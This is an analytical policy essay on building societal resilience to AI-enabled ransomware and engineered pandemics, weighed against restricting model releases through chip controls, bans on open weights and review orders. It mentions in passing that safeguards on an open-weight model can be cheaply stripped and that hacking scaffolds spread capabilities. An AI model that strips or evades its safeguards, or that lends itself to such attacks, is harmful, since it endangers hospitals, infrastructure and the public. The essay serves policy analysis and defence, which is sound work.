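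Buildings can reduce infections through ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers usually point them at the air above people's heads. Far-UVC, a shorter wavelength, barely penetrates the skin and could treat the air people are breathing. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, far-UVC lamps removed about 98% of airborne bacteria while researchers kept adding more.

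The evidence from ordinary buildings is much weaker. A randomised trial of conventional ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found a difference in respiratory infections that was too small to rule out chance, although a further analysis suggested about 12% fewer infections over the whole trial. People also catch infections in rooms without lamps. Far-UVC lamps can produce ozone, and they cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each, so equipping every school and hospital would be expensive, and the benefit is uncertain.

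Early detection gives the other measures more time. If cases double every four days, an alarm raised 12 days earlier comes when there are an eighth as many cases. Laboratories already test sewage for known viruses such as polio, but these tests will miss a newly designed one. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic fragments in a sample whatever their source, and software looks for sequences that become more common from week to week. If one fragment in ten million came from a new virus, a run of a billion fragments would contain about 100 of them. The sequencing alone might cost around a thousand dollars per run, and a country would need regular runs at many sites. Such systems exist mostly as pilot programmes.

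Vaccines can now be designed faster than they can be tested and produced. Moderna gave the first volunteer its Covid-19 vaccine about nine weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most of the remaining months went on trials and production. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to get from sequence to authorised vaccine in 100 days by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and preparing trial sites and factories in advance. No one has yet come close. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used the same technology as Moderna's.

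Defenders need all of these measures because biology probably favours the attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which concludes that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. DNA screening makes an attack harder to prepare, but only measures like these can limit the damage after a release.

### Working without computers

Ransomware gangs look for backups and destroy them, so at least one copy has to be offline or impossible to change. A hospital also needs to know how long restoring its systems will take. If it has 2,000 computers and its staff can rebuild 100 a day, the work will take 20 days. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the emergency department or the pharmacy comes first. Until the computers are back, staff have to order blood tests, record doses and identify patients on paper, which younger staff may never have done. A rehearsal with the computers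 switched off will show them which forms are missing.

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro shows how much preparation can help. In March 2019 ransomware spread through its network, which served about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay. It had good backups, and many of its plants could switch to manual operation, so the smelters kept running. Output in the division that makes shaped aluminium parts fell to about half its normal level in the first days, but recovered to 70–80% within about a week, except in one unit. The attack still cost the company about $70 million in the first half of the year.

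Ireland's health service was much less prepared when criminals encrypted about 80% of its computer systems in May 2021. The criminals gave it the decryption key for free six days later, but restoring all the servers took until September. The consultancy PwC, which reviewed the attack, could not say whether the health service would have recovered fully from its backups without the key. The same intruders also entered the network of Ireland's Department of Health, but antivirus software and tools that investigators had just installed stopped the ransomware there.

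A factory is easier to run by hand than a hospital, so the contrast is not entirely fair to the Irish. An organisation's recovery also depends on other organisations. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly afterwards, but flights were still late because staff couldn't get to work. Similarly, a hospital that restores its records in two days may still have to cancel operations if the laboratory that tests its blood samples is offline.

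### Promises and payments

The largest sums in this field are pledges. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include medical research and technical solutions to AI resilience, but the foundation did not say in its announcement how much each would get. Bengio and colleagues list several much smaller commitments, including a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in seed grants from AISI. They compare these with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

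Less money has reached the people doing the work. The US defence research agency DARPA paid $29.5 million in prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws automatically. In the 2025 final, the systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund had invested more than €23 million in about 60 open-source projects by late 2024. In 2021 the US Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of states and local governments, but government auditors reported that only about $172 million had gone out in grants by August 2024.

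AI developers mostly give credits for the use of their own models. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing. Credits cost a developer less than their face value and may bring in future customers, but they can't pay for a maintainer's day off from another job or for a hospital's new X-ray viewer.

Resilience is underfunded partly because the benefits go to people who do not pay. Suppose that rewriting the image library in Rust would cost $500,000 and save each of the 1,000 companies that use it $2,000. Together the companies would save $2 million, four times the cost, but no company will spend $500,000 to save $2,000. Each would rather wait for another to pay. The hospitals and patients who would also benefit may never have heard of the library.

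Governments can solve this problem by paying for the work themselves or by making it profitable. Bengio and colleagues mention tax credits, public procurement and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to buy a product before anyone has developed it. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. A government could make a similar promise for fast vaccines or verified medical software.

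Countries and companies may also pay out of self-interest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that success in the competition over AI depends on the benefit that remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that adopts advanced AI later but suffers less damage could overtake the leader. This gives a bank good reason to protect its own systems, but less reason to pay for repairing the image library, because its competitors would benefit from the repair as much as it would.

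### Making software companies pay for damage

Legal liability would give the maker of the X-ray viewer a reason to update the image library, because the maker would bear some of the cost of an attack. But software licences usually exclude most claims against the maker. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, but Congress passed no such law before the administration left office.

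The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to anything sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A manufacturer may be liable for failing to supply a security update. Volunteers who develop free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their library into a commercial product is liable for defects in the library.

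The directive covers harm to individuals, so a patient hurt by the attack could claim compensation from the viewer's maker, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of cancelled operations. Proving that a delay caused an injury will often be hard. Higher costs might also drive small suppliers out of business and leave hospitals with fewer products. Insurers can apply pressure sooner by refusing to cover hospitals without offline backups, but a hospital that can't afford the backups then loses its insurance as well.

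Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, raise the objection that talk of resilience can make the spread of AI seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it. A company that releases a powerful model gets the revenue, while a hospital it has never dealt with pays for the new network. Liability for software makers partly addresses this objection by moving some of that cost to the viewer's manufacturer, but it does not extend to the developer of the AI model that the criminals used.

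### Places with the risk but not the means

An open-weight model is available everywhere on the day of its release, including in places that have no one able to defend against it. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants governments to give small utilities, schools and local authorities tested tools and instructions for using them, because few of them have staff who could build defences. A town with one computer technician may struggle even to apply for a grant.

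Poorer countries have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 ransomware attacks led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, and hospitals went back to paper after a later attack on the public health system. The US government promised $25 million to help rebuild the country's defences, but not until almost a year after the first attack. Many countries are poorer than Costa Rica and have fewer rich allies. The gap was at least as wide in medicine during the pandemic. By the end of 2021 about three quarters of people in rich countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

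Defences built into software are much easier to share than those that depend on local staff. A verified image library costs nothing to copy, and a browser that updates itself protects a clinic in Malawi as well as one in Boston, if the computer is new enough to run it. Rebuilding a network or tracing the contacts of infected people takes trained local staff. Public money for shared software would therefore help poor countries at little extra cost, but they would still need help to train and pay people. A developer that judges a release safe because American hospitals are ready for it is ignoring most of the hospitals that criminals could attack.

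### How to tell whether resilience works

Researchers have started to measure resilience with indicators. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, first tested on Australia, covers what makes a society vulnerable to a given risk and how well it could cope with an immediate shock and adapt over the longer term. Simons and colleagues used the framework to assess what a company that deploys AI agents contributes to each of these, and tested this approach on Microsoft's public documents. Such indicators make comparisons possible, but a document can show that a company has a plan without showing that the plan would work.

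Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey of 409 respondents in 57 countries. In Europe and North America, 15% lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America. These differences fit the unequal distribution of money and staff, but the survey measured confidence, which can be misplaced. Irish officials might also have expressed confidence in April 2021, the month before the ransomware attack on Ireland's health service.

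Results from exercises are better evidence of resilience than statistics on real attacks. A hospital can time how long it takes to restore a randomly chosen system, and testers can record how far they get when they start from the X-ray viewer. Statistics on real attacks are harder to interpret because rich hospitals may spend more on security and also attract more criminals, so a simple comparison could make good defences look useless.

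The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI-related risks, and most of its examples come from dangers that did not involve AI. The measures can still help, since an offline backup, for example, restores files the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the ransomware. But a security team that can handle one intrusion a month might not be able to handle ten in a week.

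### Years of adaptation against months of warning

The strongest doubt about resilience is whether it can be built quickly enough. Defenders had under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a comparable open-weight model, while hospitals often keep medical equipment for ten years or more. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and note that societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking.

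One reply is that defenders need not wait for a warning. Most of the useful measures work against many kinds of attack, so people can start on them before anyone knows what the next model will do. The times in this table are rough estimates for a single organisation, except in the last row:

| Measure | Time to put in place | Can begin before the threat is known |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger logins and automatic browser updates | Days to weeks | Yes |
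| Offline backups and a practice restoration | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Separate networks for medical equipment | Months to years | Yes |
| Replacement of an old X-ray viewer | Years | Yes |
| Vaccine for a new virus | Almost eleven months at best so far | Only in part |

A late defence is also better than none, because criminals will go on using the capability for years after it spreads. If the hospital isolates its viewer a year after the release of GLM-5.3, it will have been exposed to attacks for the first year but will be safer in every later one. AI can speed up some of the work, as the proofs for 123 libraries show.

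These replies are fairly convincing for software, where the main obstacle is that people put off measures they could take now. They are weaker for a contagious virus, which could spread around the world before a vaccine was ready. Until then, people would have to rely on whatever respirators, air filters and detection systems governments had already paid for.

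## When is restriction still worth its cost?

It would be far better if nobody made a virus that could spread around the world before there was a vaccine. Restricting AI models that could help someone make one is one way to reduce the chance of that happening. But restrictions also take tools away from vaccine researchers and security staff, and somebody has to enforce them. They are worth these drawbacks only for some capabilities.

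### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for restriction. It proposes making dual-use technologies available to anyone if they mainly help defenders, and restricting those that mainly help attackers if their misuse could be catastrophic. If a technology mainly helps attackers but the harm would stay local, the paper describes the right policy as debatable.

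Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A virus multiplies while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. Power and water companies may leave software unpatched for years because they can't switch it off or because its developer has gone out of business. They imagine hackers making thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

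The case for restriction depends largely on how much harm a single successful attack could do. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Sarin doesn't spread from person to person, but if a similar group used AI to make a contagious pathogen, waiting to learn from the first attack would be far too dangerous.

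Hendrycks and colleagues propose three layers of protection. The first, compute security, means tracking advanced AI chips as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips had not moved. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and disable itself in a forbidden country. They focus on chips because the computing power used to train a model has a correlation of over 95% with its test scores.

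Information security means protecting model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect to keep out the most capable governments, because trying could take years and drive away the Chinese researchers American companies depend on. AI security covers refusals, filters and identity checks, which could let a virologist use functions that are blocked for anonymous users.

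They would make government tests of these safeguards compulsory, but they doubt that traditional licensing suits AI, because good practice can change every year and few agencies could keep up. They suggest the law could instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. This would put some of the cost of an attack on the developer, which the EU's new product liability rules do not.

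Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists, because terrorists could use such models to engineer pathogens. They think rival governments would cooperate out of self-preservation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 showed that one country's controls can do little. Z.ai built and published the model despite being on the US Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

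No such ban is in force, and it would be hard to say which models it would cover. OpenAI's o3 outscored most experts on a virology test, and given how far open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones, some have probably already matched its score. But a high score does not show that a model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work, which is the ability a ban would most need to cover.

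### The case for relying mainly on resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will probably resemble those of earlier inventions such as electricity and the internet. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises their essay and agrees that the economic evidence so far fits it. He is much less confident that it is right about the dangers. AI models acquire abilities that even their developers did not expect, and he thinks this may force the government to stop companies from selling some models.

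In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary when it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause them, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They do not rule out such measures, but they want a better justification the more of these features a measure has. The June order against Anthropic, which came after their essay, had all three.

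They also point out that societies have absorbed dangerous digital tools before. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major websites, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. Software makers responded by improving their products and patching them faster, and some paid people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict computers. Automated testing tools called fuzzers could soon find far more flaws than people could, and they became mainly defensive even though anyone could download them. This precedent is weaker for the latest models, because a fuzzer only finds inputs that crash a program and a skilled person still has to turn the crash into an attack, whereas GLM-5.3 can do both.

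For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would act on the steps between a model's advice and an attack. They recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI to reveal gaps in the controls. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, it would fail suddenly, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

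This is only a partial answer to Thompson. Respirators and offline backups protect against threats nobody predicted, so unexpected AI abilities are a good reason to have them. But if the first surprise were a pandemic, the defences would have to exist already, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been bad at building them. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a single executive order can restrict a company. Resilience is probably the better policy in the long run, but it doesn't settle what to do in the years before it works.

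### Surveillance, concentrated power and missing tools

Any restriction requires someone to watch the people it covers. Chip tracking reveals where customers keep their computers, and identity checks give AI companies copies of passports. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that this had real drawbacks. Enforcing a ban on open-weight models would be far more intrusive because the copies are on private computers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government that is serious about nonproliferation to keep demanding new powers, so they ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop and whether, for instance, they would restrict where leading AI researchers may travel.

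Restriction also gives a lot of power to whoever decides on exceptions. President Trump's 2 June order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before the most capable models are released. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no authority to block a launch. Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market anyway, and OpenAI then waited for official approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely.

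The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. It warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. That example is hypothetical, and the Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration. But the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the voluntary programme had become compulsory in practice.

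The legal basis is doubtful too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a "strained fit" for the June order, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop compulsory licensing unless Congress authorised it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the government still had not published the rules of its review, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

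The export-control order also took Mythos 5 away from the trusted defenders the model was meant for. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported on 27 June that the Commerce Secretary had allowed Anthropic to restore their access, about two weeks after the shutdown.

### What a few months can buy

Both camps see value in a short delay. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, but is not a permanent solution. Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary tests before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. This is the same idea as Toner's adaptation buffer.

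A made-up example shows how much a restriction's value depends on what defenders do. Suppose attacks with a new capability would cause $100 million in losses a month until defenders had spent six months preparing, and $25 million a month after that. Suppose also that a restriction keeps the capability from attackers for four months.

| | Losses in the first year |
|---|---|
| No delay, defenders start at once | $750 million |
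| Four-month delay, defenders start when it ends | $650 million |
| Four-month delay, defenders start at once | $350 million |

The delay saves $100 million if defenders ignore it and $400 million if they use it. If the delay costs legitimate users $200 million, it is worthwhile only if defenders use it.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect restriction to bring a delay of a few months at most, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope that controlling chips would hold back terrorists for longer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect short delays. People can make a system more capable without training a better model, for example by letting it work longer on each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

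Users can also build a scaffold, software that gives a model tools and organises its work on a long task. Once someone publishes a good scaffold for hacking, anyone can combine it with an open-weight model they already have, so a dangerous capability could spread even if no one releases new weights. Goemans and colleagues, many of whom work at Google DeepMind, still want controls on models but see societal resilience as a necessary complement.

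People also disagree about how much defenders can do during a delay. Four months is enough to update browsers and test backups, but not to clear the backlog of unpatched flaws or rebuild a hospital's network. People who are optimistic about repair will think a short delay is enough, while pessimists may want a longer one but must then accept more surveillance and official power to enforce it.

### Policy on open-weight models at the end of 2026

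Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the US government's review of new models exempts open-weight models made by American companies. Nobody can recall these models once they are released. The exemption still makes some sense while they trail the best closed models, because publishing one then gives attackers little that is new. It would not be justified for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability that no other public model had.

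On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that American companies are coming to depend on these models because they are cheap and nearly as good as the leading ones, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, keeping an inventory of the AI components in products, and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

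These recommendations have no legal force. Most of those Smalley lists would affect which models American companies use, but would not keep GLM-5.3 from criminals. The chairmen describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An American ban on DeepSeek would not have protected those institutions. The report's proposals to share information about threats and strengthen defences are more relevant to misuse. The report also mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Such restrictions might lengthen the delay more than anything Congress could do.

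Several bills would go further, though Congress had scheduled no votes on the main Senate proposals when attention turned to the November elections. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order would be useless against an open-weight model. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

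Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that three other Senate bills, including one to ban superintelligence, had no timetable for votes. A bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones had made some progress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

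### Five questions to ask before restricting a capability

The two camps' arguments lead to five questions, which have different answers for automated exploit-building and for AI help with dangerous pathogens:

| Question | Automated exploit-building | AI help with dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Can spread be delayed, and for how long? | Yes, by about four to seven months on past evidence | Probably, but nobody has measured the lag well |
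| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch | Often none, or a vaccine after the outbreak starts |
| How fast does it reach users? | Days for browsers, a year or more for some hospitals | Almost eleven months at best so far |
| How bad is one failure? | Usually local and recoverable | Possibly a pandemic |
| Is there a physical bottleneck? | No, a computer is enough | Yes: DNA, materials, equipment and laboratory skill |

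The government should first consider whether a restriction can delay attackers' access, because restricting a capability they can already download achieves nothing, however dangerous it is. Any delay should last at least until a fix has reached most users, or as close to that as the spread of the capability allows. If failure would be catastrophic, a restriction can be justified even if it imposes greater burdens. If there is a physical bottleneck, the government can control that too, which may be less burdensome and last longer than controlling the model.

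### Applying the questions to exploit-building

For exploit-building, the answers support a short restriction with a fixed end. A developer could give a new model only to defenders, including small suppliers and maintainers, for a few months and then release it more widely with safeguards. Most public money should go into repairing flaws and installing patches, because attackers will soon have a similar model.

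Whether restriction is worthwhile has to be judged separately for each level of capability. Restricting models at the level of Mythos Preview became pointless once anyone could download GLM-5.3. Limiting the strongest functions of GPT-6 Astra may still be worthwhile, at least until an open-weight model matches them.

This conclusion assumes that society can recover from an attack. If hackers could destroy enough transformers to leave a whole region without power for a year, a single successful attack would be much closer to a pandemic. Governments should then restrict tools for attacking power grids for as long as they can, even if they release general hacking tools after a few months. If nearly every hospital installed patches within a week, however, a delay of only a month or two might be enough.

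### Applying the questions to pathogens

Delaying the release of a model that poses biological risks can be worthwhile even if defenders don't use the extra time. Suppose publishing the model's weights would raise the chance of an engineered pandemic by one in a thousand each year, and such a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, or about $830 million a month. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier example, but they make one month's delay worth about twice as much as the four-month delay in that example, which defenders used well.

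Developers should therefore keep strong safeguards on hosted models as long as the safeguards make a difference. They should also withhold a model's weights if an uplift trial shows that the model would help novices make a dangerous pathogen. Virologists would need a quick way to get approved access, or the restriction would slow the vaccine research that people will need if the restriction fails.

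Governments should not rely on the model's safeguards alone when most attackers also have to obtain DNA and equipment. If safeguards stopped half of would-be attackers and screening of DNA and equipment orders stopped nine in ten of the rest, 5% would get through both. With screening alone, 10% would get through, assuming the two measures fail independently. Restricting the model can therefore be worthwhile even when screening stops most attackers. On these figures, a government that can manage only one measure should choose screening, because safeguards alone would let half of attackers through.

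The weakest assumption here is that AI advice makes a large difference to a novice in a laboratory. If practical skill is the main obstacle, the restriction mostly burdens legitimate researchers, and a government would do better to concentrate on controlling materials. The same is true if a public open-weight model already gives the dangerous help, because restricting a new closed model would be too late. Uplift trials that include the best open-weight models would test both possibilities.
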